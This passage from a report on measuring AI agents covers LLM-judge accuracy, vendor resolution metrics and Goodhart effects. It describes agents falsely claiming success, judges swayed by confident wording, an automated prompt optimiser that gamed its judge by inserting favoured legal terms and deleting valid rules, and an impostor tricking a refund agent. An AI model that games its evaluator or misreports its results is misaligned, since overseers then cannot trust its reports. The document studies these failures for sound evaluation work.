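| PPI | 1.8 points |
| PPI++ | 1.7 points |

Even with 10,000 judged runs, a judge this weak reduces the error by only about a fifth compared with using the labels alone. Chen and colleagues also prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples.

PPI requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the runs being scored. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the labelled and scored runs contain different shares of good runs, while Rogan-Gladen stays correct as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The retailer should therefore use PPI++ when its labelled runs are a random sample and Rogan-Gladen when they are a collection of known failures. Neither method corrects for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead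 but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### How well judges grade agent runs

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated support desk much like the retailer's. A script produced correct runs, and software made faulty ones by inserting a single error, such as a skipped eligibility check, a refund of the wrong amount or an invented promise. This gave exact labels for 100 correct and 300 faulty runs without human grading.

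| Grader | Correct runs passed | Faulty runs failed | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, sees only request and reply | 67% | 61% | 0.28 |
| 14B model, checks every step | 100% | 86% | 0.86 |
| 8B model, checks every step | 0% | 99% | −0.01 |
| Code with eight rules | 100% | 67% | 0.67 |

14B and 8B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. The judge that saw only the reply did not detect any of the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It marked between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs as failures, depending on the type of fault, but it marked the correct versions of those runs as failures equally often. When the same model checked every step, it caught all 200 of these faults, but only 9 of the 50 invented promises in the replies. Taking a majority vote over three verdicts brought no measurable gain.

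These faults are artificial, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot. The step-checking judge failed none of the correct runs, but the sample was small, so the true rate at which it fails correct runs could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs it failed would be faulty.

Over-crediting, or passing a failed run, is the more expensive mistake for the retailer. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it by improving the judge's rubric, its written grading criteria. A judge graded τ-bench runs with known results. A model then read the runs the judge had graded wrongly, along with the correct grades, and revised the rubric. The researchers kept the version whose grades best matched the labels on a second set of runs and tested it on 62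 new ones.

| | Generic rubric | Induced rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed, out of 52 | 9 (17.3%) | 6 (11.5%) |
| Good runs passed, out of 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Agreement with the benchmark | 73% | 77% |
| *J* | 0.03 | 0.08 |

False passes fell by a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly half. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.248). On a shopping benchmark, false passes fell from 23 to 22 out of 47.

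Both judges were also close to useless, since they passed only two of the ten good runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the benchmark 84% of the time, more than either of them. Adding four labelled examples to the generic rubric, a popular shortcut, raised the number of false passes from 9 to 17. The study used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might benefit more or less from an induced rubric.

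Judges can also be too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs labelled by experts. General language models passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, though 77% to 89% of the runs they passed were successful. Kev-4B, a small specialised judge, passed 88% of the successful runs, but only 65% of the runs it passed were successful. Because Kev-4B outputs a probability, a team can raise the pass threshold to reduce false passes, but this increases false fails. The judges received shortened versions of the pages and no screenshots, which may explain some of their errors. They were good at detecting needless repetition but poor at detecting unintended side effects, which for a refund agent might include changing a customer's address.

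### Confident wording, length and model family

Advani asked five judges to tell agents' false claims of success on τ²-bench from real successes. None scored above 0.65 on the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is chance. Neither a checklist nor the full task specification raised the best score. Judges rated runs containing words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual result. In a small follow-up test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. This test is better evidence than the ratings that wording affects verdicts, because the rest of the run stayed the same.

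These judges did much worse than Mohammadi's step-checking judge, probably because that judge could check each step against a short written procedure, while Advani's judges had to work out whether a long conversation had produced the right result. Advani's judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges are more likely to pass a failed run when it is long. In Advani's tests on personal apps, judges treated long sequences of tool calls as a sign of completion, even when no call had changed anything. Quinn and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with their generic judge passing 5 of the 18 failed runs in the shortest third and none of the 17 in the longest.

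Evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker for agents than for ordinary text. Quinn and colleagues cite a 2024 paper which found that models favour text they wrote themselves, but they could not test this because they used the same model as agent and judge. Fiedler's results allow a rough check, because one judge, Gemma 4 31B, came from the same family as Gemma 3, one of the models it graded. In biology, Gemma 4 31B placed Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 11.5 points and Mistral Large placed it behind by 12.7, although Gemma 3 was actually ahead. Any family bias was therefore small compared with the error the two judges shared. This is only one comparison on exam answers, so a retailer whose agent and judge come from the same company should still also measure specificity with a judge from another company.

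### Errors of human reviewers

Every correction above treats the experts' labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone agents, with two to four students per run. On average, two students agreed on whether a run succeeded 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. If their errors were independent and equally common, each student was wrong about 6% of the time. Errors they shared would not show up as disagreement.

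These were students judging whether an agent had completed a task on a phone. Experts can differ more when quality is a matter of judgement. In METR's study of code changes, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

When failures are rare, an expert error rate of 6% can make most "bad" labels wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refund runs are bad and an expert mislabels 6% of both the good and the bad runs. The expert correctly labels 94 runs as bad but also labels 594 good runs as bad, so 86% of the "bad" labels are wrong. Measured against these labels, a perfect judge would appear to have a specificity of about 14%. A second expert should therefore review every run labelled bad and a random sample of those labelled good. Reviewing only the runs where the judge and the expert disagree would miss the mistakes they share.

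Reviewers may also defer to a plausible answer, which psychologists call automation bias. A staff member who reads the agent's confident explanation first may look for reasons to accept it. Experts who validate a judge should therefore record their own grade before they see the judge's. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, took this precaution by comparing its human annotators' labels with those a reviewer had made before seeing the annotators' labels.

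Fatigue is a particular risk in work like refund approval, where nearly every case is correct and attention can drift. At an error rate of 1%, someone who approved everything without reading would be right 99% of the time. The retailer can measure how often staff catch errors by adding proposals with known faults to the queue and blocking their payment. If staff reject 80 out of 100 faulty proposals, their specificity is about 0.80, with a margin of error of 8 points. The retailer can then compare rejection rates at the start and end of a shift, or for persuasive and plain explanations of the same faulty refund.

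Labels described as expert may not all come from experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in one production test set. A model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so the agreement measured on that set was mostly agreement with another model.

### What the labels can establish

With 300 careful labels and PPI++, the retailer can conclude that between about 80% and 87% of this version's runs were good, by these experts' standard and for this mix of requests. If it labels separate samples of 300 for two versions, it can reliably tell them apart only when they differ by more than about 5 points.

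The correction does not make individual verdicts more reliable. Of the runs the judge passes, 9% are bad. At 10,000 requests a day, it would pass about 830 bad runs, so it could not replace staff approval. Its fail verdicts are more useful, because 83% of them are for bad runs that staff should look at.

Measuring the rate of rare, serious mistakes requires far more labels or a direct check in code. If experts review 300 runs and find no refund to the wrong customer, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At 10,000 runs a day, that would be 100 such refunds a day.

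## What customer and developer metrics count as success

Expert grading is slow, so companies mostly monitor deployed agents using signals their software already records. A customer-service system logs whether a customer asked for a person, wrote back or left a rating. A code repository logs whether developers accepted a change and whether they later undid it. Each signal is a proxy metric, an easily recorded quantity that a company uses in place of the outcome it wants. A retailer, for example, wants every customer to get the refund its policy allows, but its software does not record that directly.

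### How vendors define the terms

Vendors use similar words for different events, so a success rate means little without its definition.

- Deflection means that a conversation does not reach a person. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, counts any conversation that does not end in escalation, meaning a handover to staff. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, the documentation for an agent made by the software company Intercom, includes customers who leave before getting an answer and those who leave after reacting badly to one.
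- Containment is the share of interactions that an agent handles without a handover, according to Lazzaro (2026), in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, an article published by the vendor Ada. Like deflection, it counts customers who give up as successes.
- Assumed resolution means that the customer received an answer and left without asking for a person or replying negatively. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* calls a similar outcome "resolved implied". For agents that plan their own steps, it applies when a session times out and the agent is not waiting for the user's input. Satisfied customers, customers who gave up and customers who went to find a phone number all look the same.
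- Confirmed resolution requires a positive reply after the last answer, such as "Ok thanks". It leaves out satisfied customers who simply close the window, and it includes customers who say thank you for a refund that never arrives.
- Repeat contact means that the same customer starts a new conversation soon after a resolution. Fin's reports use windows of 24, 48 and 72 hours. They include customers who return about something else and miss those who return later, use a channel that the software doesn't record or give up.
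- Customer satisfaction (CSAT) covers only people who answer a survey. In Fin's reports it is the percentage of ratings that are positive, while Microsoft uses the average score out of five.

Metric definitions can differ even within one company. Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* warns that these two products calculate resolution, escalation and abandonment rates differently.

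### One set of conversations, many success rates

Suppose the retailer runs a short trial in which the refund agent pays refunds without staff approval, and logs 1,000 conversations. Its engineers then check each result against the returns policy.

| How the conversation ended | Conversations | Right result from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Handover, because a company rule required it | 100 | – |
| Handover, because the customer asked for a person after an answer | 100 | – |
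| Customer left before the agent answered | 100 | 0 |
| Customer objected to the answer and left | 50 | 30 |
| Customer thanked the agent | 250 | 230 |
| Customer left in silence after an answer | 400 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 510 |

The 30 customers who objected despite getting the correct result had been refused, as the policy required. The 20 who said thank you despite getting the wrong result had been overpaid. Of the 150 silent customers who got the wrong result, 90 wrote again within 72 hours, 40 phoned or wrote later, and 20 gave up.

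Sixty customers rated their conversation, 48 of them positively. The retailer could now report any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection, Fin | 800 / 900 | 89% |
| Deflection, Zendesk, or containment | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Customer satisfaction | 48 / 60 | 80% |
| Resolution rate, Fin | 650 / 900 | 72% |
| Resolved, as a share of all conversations | 650 / 1,000 | 65% |
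| Resolved, with no repeat contact in 72 hours | 560 / 1,000 | 56% |
| Right result from the agent alone | 510 / 1,000 | 51% |
| Confirmed resolution | 250 / 1,000 | 25% |

Fin's rates are based on 900 conversations because they exclude the 100 that a company rule sent to staff. The 650 resolutions consist of 250 confirmed and 400 assumed ones.

Subtracting repeat contacts brings the resolution rate close to the true figure, which supports Angselius Schönbeck's advice in *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* to track repeat contacts for 48 or 72 hours. The match is partly luck, because the 560 conversations still include 80 wrong results and leave out the 30 correct refusals, and these errors partly cancel out. Angselius Schönbeck also recommends surveys that ask whether the company solved the problem, which is a different question from whether the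 customer was satisfied.

In Fin's documentation, the repeat contact rate is a share of all conversations in the period, not just the resolved ones. If the 90 returning customers each start one new conversation, there are 1,090 conversations and the 72-hour rate is about 8%, even though 14% of the resolved conversations led to another contact.

The satisfaction score comes from the 6% of customers who responded, so the share of all customers who were satisfied could be anywhere from 5% to 99%, depending on how the rest felt. More responses would narrow this range, but satisfaction would still be a poor guide to accuracy, because a customer may be happy with an overpayment and angry about a correct refusal.

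### When the formula changes

A success rate can rise without any change in the agent. In June and July 2026, Intercom changed how it calculates the resolution rate of its agent, Fin, by removing conversations in which Fin had no chance to answer from the denominator. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives an example with 1,000 conversations, of which Fin was active in 750, had a chance to answer 500 and resolved 250. The change raises the resolution rate from 250/750, or 33%, to 250/500, or 50%. The automation rate, which divides by all conversations, stays at 25%.

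Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes contained resolutions, in which the agent handled a request without human involvement or follow-up, from verified ones, in which additional signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome. Until 18 May 2026, only verified resolutions counted in the numerator of the reported rate, but now both do. If Zendesk verified 480 of the retailer's 1,000 conversations and classed another 170 as contained, the change would raise the reported rate from 48% to 65%.

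Both companies announced and explained the changes. Intercom argues that its new rate is a truer measure of the agent's performance, and it is reasonable to measure how often the agent succeeds when it gets the chance. But a retailer could raise this rate by sending more of the difficult topics to staff, without resolving any more requests. To track progress, it should keep the raw counts and divide the number of resolved requests by all incoming conversations.

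### The gap between 45% and 14%

A widely repeated claim is that AI deflects more than 45% of customer queries but fully resolves only 14%. Digital Applied attributes both figures to the research firm Gartner in *AI Support Deflection* (2026), but says it could not open Gartner's own pages.

Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and reported that self-service fully resolved 14% of issues. This figure covers self-service in general, not AI agents specifically. The 45% in the same press release is the share of customers who started in self-service and said the company didn't understand what they were trying to do. Because it is not a deflection rate, the survey does not support the claimed 31-point gap between deflection and resolution.

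### What a price per resolution rewards

Some vendors charge for each success, so the definition of success also determines the bill. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution, whether confirmed or assumed. Before any deductions, the retailer's 650 resolutions would cost $643.50, including $168.30 for the 170 conversations with a wrong result.

Under this definition, the vendor earns as much from a customer who leaves without replying as from one who says thank you, and nothing from one who asks for a person. The definition therefore rewards answers that end conversations. It also favours answering over asking for clarification, because Intercom charges for a resolution if the agent guesses which of two orders a customer means and she leaves, but charges nothing if the agent asks her which one and she leaves.

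When a customer asks for a person, a company can have the agent collect more details first. If the customer then stops replying, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Intercom also charges for a handover that a company has written into a Procedure, a set of steps for the agent to follow, but not for one that results from a general escalation rule. The 100 handovers that the retailer's rules require would cost $99 if the engineers wrote them into a Procedure and nothing if they used a general escalation rule.

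In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a user called bosbeest (2025) objected to charges for conversations in which staff had stepped in. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told customers at an event that a staff reply would cancel the charge. The charge actually stands unless the customer asks for further help.

Intercom addresses the incentive problem by having the agent hand frustrated customers to staff by default, at no charge. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period. Companies can also look up every conversation they paid for. These safeguards depend on the agent noticing frustration and on the customer returning to the same conversation, so a company would still pay for the 20 customers who gave up without saying anything.

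Zendesk tries to solve this problem by charging only for verified resolutions. Before the 2026 change, Zendesk described the check as 72 hours without activity, followed by an AI evaluation of whether the response was relevant. This removes some silent failures, but Zendesk's own model determines what Zendesk can charge for. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* calls this a conflict of interest. Fin competes with Zendesk, but the concern is reasonable. With any vendor, the retailer can address it by having its own staff grade a random sample of the conversations it paid for and estimate how many were false passes.

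### When easy requests go to the agent

Companies often give an agent the simple requests and leave the rest to staff. This is sensible, but it makes a direct comparison of their success rates misleading. In this example, the agent is worse than staff on both kinds of request and still has the higher overall rate:

| | Simple requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 855 of 900 (95%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) |
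| Staff | 196 of 200 (98%) | 680 of 800 (85%) | 876 of 1,000 (87.6%) |

If each had handled all 2,000 requests at the same rates, staff would have got 92% right and the agent 84%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Resolution rates can differ widely between request types. In a survey of 497 customers about older chatbots, Gartner (2023) found resolution rates of 58% for returns or cancellations and 17% for billing disputes. At those rates, a chatbot that handled mostly returns would have a much higher overall resolution rate than an identical one that handled mostly disputes.

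Comparing results within each type of request removes part of the bias, but not the part caused by differences that nobody recorded. Among customers with the same kind of return, those who insist on a person may have more complicated cases, and they reach staff already annoyed. Routing also distorts comparisons over time. When the agent takes over the simple requests, the average time staff spend on a case rises and their average customer satisfaction score may fall, even if they work as well as before.

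### Klarna's customer-service assistant

The Swedish payments company Klarna made the best-known claims for a customer-service agent. On 27 February 2024, after one month of use, it announced that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, matched them on customer satisfaction and cut repeat inquiries by 25%. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Fortune (2024) reported that this apparent success had changed how the company hired.

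In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was again recruiting people for customer service so that customers could always reach a person. He said the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant, and people had always handled the other third of the chats, so the new hiring only shifted the balance toward people.

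The announcement offers no way to check its claims about quality. Its list of results omits the response rate for the satisfaction survey, the time window for repeat inquiries, and any comparison of similar requests. If the assistant received more of the simple questions, equal satisfaction could hide worse service on each type of request, as in the example above. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, repeats the same figures on its website, but this is not a second measurement.

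If 700 people had handled 2.3 million chats a month at 11 minutes each, each would have needed about 600 hours, nearly four times a normal working month. Staff may have handled several chats at once, the 11 minutes may have included waiting, or many of the assistant's chats may have been shorter than those staff used to handle. Each of these explanations would change what the drop to two minutes means for customers.

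Siemiatkowski's later statement is evidence that Klarna's management was dissatisfied with the quality of its service. It does not establish how often the assistant gave wrong answers, whether its quality declined after the first month, or whether the problem lay in the assistant or in cuts to human support. The early figures are compatible with the later change of course, because average satisfaction can be good even when customers with disputes get poor service. Klarna would need to publish graded samples of conversations, broken down by type of request, to settle these questions.

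### Suggestions, merges, reverts and releases

Software teams can measure coding agents at several stages, from when an agent proposes a line of code to when people use the product.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | A developer kept code that the tool proposed | Code that the developer rewrote or deleted an hour later |
| Merged changes | A project took a proposed change, called a pull request, into its main code | Attempts that never became a pull request, and repairs by the reviewer |
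| Reverts | Developers undid a merged change | Faults that nobody has noticed, or that developers fixed with a new change |
| Releases | A new version reached users | Whether anyone uses it or benefits from it |

A developer's acceptance of an agent's change is the quickest signal but also the weakest, particularly where managers set targets for using AI tools. A merge is stronger evidence because the project has to decide to include the change, though some projects review changes more strictly than others. Reverts take time to appear, so recent changes look safer than older ones. A fair comparison counts reverts over the same period after each merge, such as 30 days.

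He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that the developers opened pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate, while merge and revert rates stayed flat. This is evidence against the concern that AI mainly adds changes that reviewers reject or teams soon undo. But at a flat revert rate, twice as many changes still means twice as many reverts. Suppose a team used to open 100 pull requests a month, merge 80 and revert four. At 2.09 times the volume and the same rates, it opens 209, merges 167 and reverts about eight. The team gains many useful changes, but its reviewers have twice as much to read. If they read less carefully as a result, the merge rate could stay flat while quality falls.

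Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The 180% is the upper end of their results, so the typical gap may be smaller. Review, testing and decisions about what to build may hold up releases, or developers may be splitting the same work into more pieces. A release can also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss.

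The two studies can both be right, because a team can merge twice as many sound changes and ship them in only slightly more releases. A company can look at merges and hours of review to find out whether its coding agent saves review time, but it needs to measure what happens after release, including use and faults, to find out whether customers get better software.

### What a randomised live comparison can establish

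A company can avoid routing bias with an A/B test. The retailer could randomly assign half its customers to the agent and half to staff. On average, the two groups would have the same mix of difficult requests, impatient customers and attempted fraud, and would also be alike in ways nobody recorded. Comparing them estimates the average effect of assigning a customer to that version of the agent rather than to staff, on the outcomes the retailer measures, during the trial.

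The retailer should assign customers, rather than single conversations, to groups, so that someone who writes again stays in the same group. It should also keep counting customers in the agent's group after the agent hands them over to staff. If it dropped them, only the requests the agent could finish would remain, and the routing bias would return. Even in a careful trial, if the same staff serve both groups, many handovers from the agent can lengthen the queue for everyone else and make the agent look better by comparison.

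Detecting a difference in rare harm takes far more data than detecting one in a frequent outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat contact from 14% to 12%, the retailer needs about 4,400 customers in each group, which is less than a day's traffic if each customer makes one request. If staff send one refund in 5,000 to the wrong person and the agent sends two in 5,000, the retailer needs about 118,000 requests in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference, or 24 days of all its traffic. A one-day trial would produce about one misdirected refund in the staff group and two in the agent's.

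Harm can also happen after the trial has ended. Customers may dispute a payment weeks later, with a delay like that in the insurance case described earlier. Others may avoid the agent in future. In a Gartner survey (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The retailer should keep following both groups after the trial closes. Even this would miss fraudsters who discover a weakness in the agent only once everyone is using it.

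Users' reactions are also a poor measure of harm when users like a worse answer, as they did in live tests of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. The problem is greater when someone other than the user is harmed. An impostor who persuades the agent to send him another customer's refund may thank the agent and give it five stars. The software then records a confirmed resolution, high satisfaction and no repeat contact from him. The customer who lost the money may be in the other group or outside the trial. To find such cases, the retailer has to link each complaint or disputed payment to the conversation that caused it, even when a different person started that conversation.

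## How a metric fails when people or agents optimise it

Customer and developer metrics are imperfect even when nobody tries to raise them, and they can become worse once a company uses them to choose between versions of an agent, reward staff or train a model. This effect is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claimed

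Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that he was discussing monetary targeting, in which a central bank tries to steer the economy by controlling the money supply.

In the same decade, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more officials rely on a public statistic for decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. For example, when officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, some did not record complaints until they had solved the crimes.

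The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in 1997. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart claimed that statistical regularities in economic data tend to break down when they are used for control, which can happen without anyone cheating. Campbell expected that the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more it will be corrupted and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. Strathern claimed that any measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so a single targeted metric that stays useful would refute her version.

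Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that nobody stated these laws formally. They use "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This report also uses the term for cases where the relationship only weakens.

### Metrics that were poor from the start

A gap between a metric and its goal is not by itself a Goodhart effect. In the retailer's trial, nobody had tried to raise the number of resolutions, yet only 480 of the 650 gave the customer the right result.

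Now suppose management offers the engineers a bonus for a higher resolution rate, and the engineers make the option to ask for a person harder to find. Resolutions rise by 100 to 750, but correct resolutions rise by only ten, to 490. Before the bonus, about 74 of every 100 resolutions were correct. Optimisation caused this second problem, and the retailer can detect it only if it checked a sample of results before introducing the bonus.

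A metric that was always poor needs a better definition, but one that optimisation has made unreliable might recover if the retailer stopped paying people to raise it.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which optimisation can separate a metric from its goal.

**Regressional** failure occurs because a score reflects both quality and luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If engineers test many versions of the refund agent and keep the top scorer, that version will probably score lower when they test it again. Every inexact metric has this problem to some extent.

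In an **extremal** failure, a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at unusual ones. Suppose past versions of the refund agent took six to 12 messages per request, and those with shorter conversations made fewer mistakes because they asked fewer needless questions. If engineers push the average down to three messages, the agent may start skipping the identity check. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens extremal failure to extrapolation and regressional failure to interpolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because past data contain no examples of them.

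A **causal** failure occurs when somebody changes the metric without changing what made it informative. Suppose the refund agent writes longer explanations when it has looked up the order, so long explanations tend to accompany correct refunds. Telling it to write more will lengthen every explanation without correcting any refund. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long.

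A metric fails in an **adversarial** way when somebody with different goals exploits it. If staff review only refunds above $100, a fraudster may ask for two refunds of $60. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them.

The mechanisms can occur together, and each can produce a rising score without better results. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, therefore call the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" and ask for evidence of the mechanism itself. For an agent, that evidence might look like this:

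| Mechanism | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The chosen version scores lower on new tasks of the same kind |
| Extremal | Metric and goal agree within the old range of values but not outside it |
| Causal | An experiment raises the metric and leaves the goal unchanged |
| Adversarial | Records show a person or agent looking for the weakness and using it |

### How much luck the best of 20 versions needs

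Suppose the retailer's engineers write 20 versions of the agent's instructions, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and test each version once on 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The winner is therefore expected to score about 85%, although it is no better than the others. The excess grows slowly as the engineers try more versions:

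| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points |

Using the same 200 tasks for every version can reduce the excess. Suppose every version always passes the same 120 tasks and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 80. Only those 80 tasks can make the scores differ, and the winner's expected excess falls to 4.2 points. If every version always passed the same 160 tasks and always failed the other 40, every score would be 80% and the winner would have no excess.

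Shared tasks can still be easier or harder than real requests, which shifts all 20 scores together. The same version still wins, but the shift affects how well its score predicts its performance in use.

In practice, some versions are better than others. Suppose the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 points around 80%, and the errors are again independent. A third of the variance in scores then comes from differences in true pass rate and two-thirds from random error. The highest-scoring of 20 versions is expected to score 86.5%, but its expected true rate is only 82.2%. The engineers can estimate that rate using Bayes' theorem, which here means adding a third of the winner's lead to the average score. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional mechanism the easiest to beat because this kind of adjustment can correct for it.

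Choosing the winner still gains 2.2 points in this example. With 100 versions, the expected gain rises to 2.9 points, so the extra 80 versions help a little.

An optimised design can also score highest without a clear lead. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, optimised the prompts of a single agent and of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the team scored 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks (*p* = 0.80). The team used 1.8 times as many model calls per task, so a company that looked only at the ranking would pay more without a clear gain in score.

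### When harder selection stops helping

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens when a company selects ever more strictly on a metric. In their model, the metric *M* is the goal *G* plus an error ξ that is independent of the goal:

*M* = *G* + ξ

Whether stricter selection helps depends on how often large errors occur. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, very large errors are extremely rare. The average quality of the top candidates then keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, even though the correlation between metric and goal among them falls very slowly towards zero.

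When a metric's error is exponentially distributed and the goal has a maximum, selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving the result. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average error is 0.2. Choosing the top 20% by score gives an average quality of about 0.81, and choosing the top 1% or 0.01% gives the same average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect, because further optimisation neither helps nor harms.

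Selecting harder on a metric can become harmful when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but not negligible, as in a power-law distribution. If the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from large errors, and the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart effect.

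In an invented example, an automated search produces 1,000 versions of the refund agent, with true pass rates spread evenly between 70% and 90%. The test measures 999 of them perfectly, but one version of average reliability triggers a fault in the grader and scores 100%.

| Versions kept, by score | Their expected true pass rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80.0% |
| Top 100 | 88.9% |
| Top 20 | 89.3% |
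| Top 5 | 88.0% |
| Top 1 | 80.0% |

The version that scores highest on the metric is no better than one chosen at random. It would be worse than random if bad versions were more likely to trigger the fault. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the size of the metric's error can depend on the goal, optimising the metric can do unlimited harm in the worst case.

The suggested limits for heavy-tailed errors are much stricter than common practice. If the metric and goal have a correlation of 0.9, a company should select at least the top 49%. To select only the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would be far too cautious for normally distributed errors. With a correlation of 0.9, the top 1% would then be 2.4 standard deviations better than average, compared with 0.7 for the top 49%.

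The source of the retailer's measurement errors determines which result applies. Random variation in a pass rate over 200 tasks is close to normal, so choosing among 20 hand-written versions is fairly safe. A fault in the grader can produce one very large error, and an automated search that tries thousands of versions is much more likely to find it.

### An optimiser that learned its judge's habits

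Wahi (September 2026) reports on automated loops that optimised prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In each round, one model changed the instructions, the system tested the result, and software kept the change if the score did not fall. The scores came wholly or partly from a model judge.

In the compliance work, the agent had to flag faulty clauses and explain its reasons, and a judge compared those reasons with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain legal terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

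This fits the causal mechanism, because good explanations had tended to contain these terms and the optimiser added them without improving the reasoning. The compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each result comes from a single run. But repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a jump this large.

Errors elsewhere in the grading process also misled the loops:

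- A data-processing fault labelled a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant. The agent had correctly flagged the omission, so the optimiser treated the flag as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from its instructions.
- In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a code judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to be closer to the reference scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software chose the broken prompt as the winner.

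The obvious remedy is to improve the judge. Wahi tried this over six rounds with the code judge, comparing its scores with reference scores for 54 code directories:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% |
| 5 | Score limits for another type of leak | 42.6% |
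| 6 | Reasons written before the score | 51.9% |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric did not help and that changing the order of the output did. The first conclusion is reasonable for this judge, but the evidence for the second is weaker than the paper suggests. Agreement rose only from 25 directories in round 1 to 28 in round 6, which could be due to chance, and a model had produced most of the reference scores.

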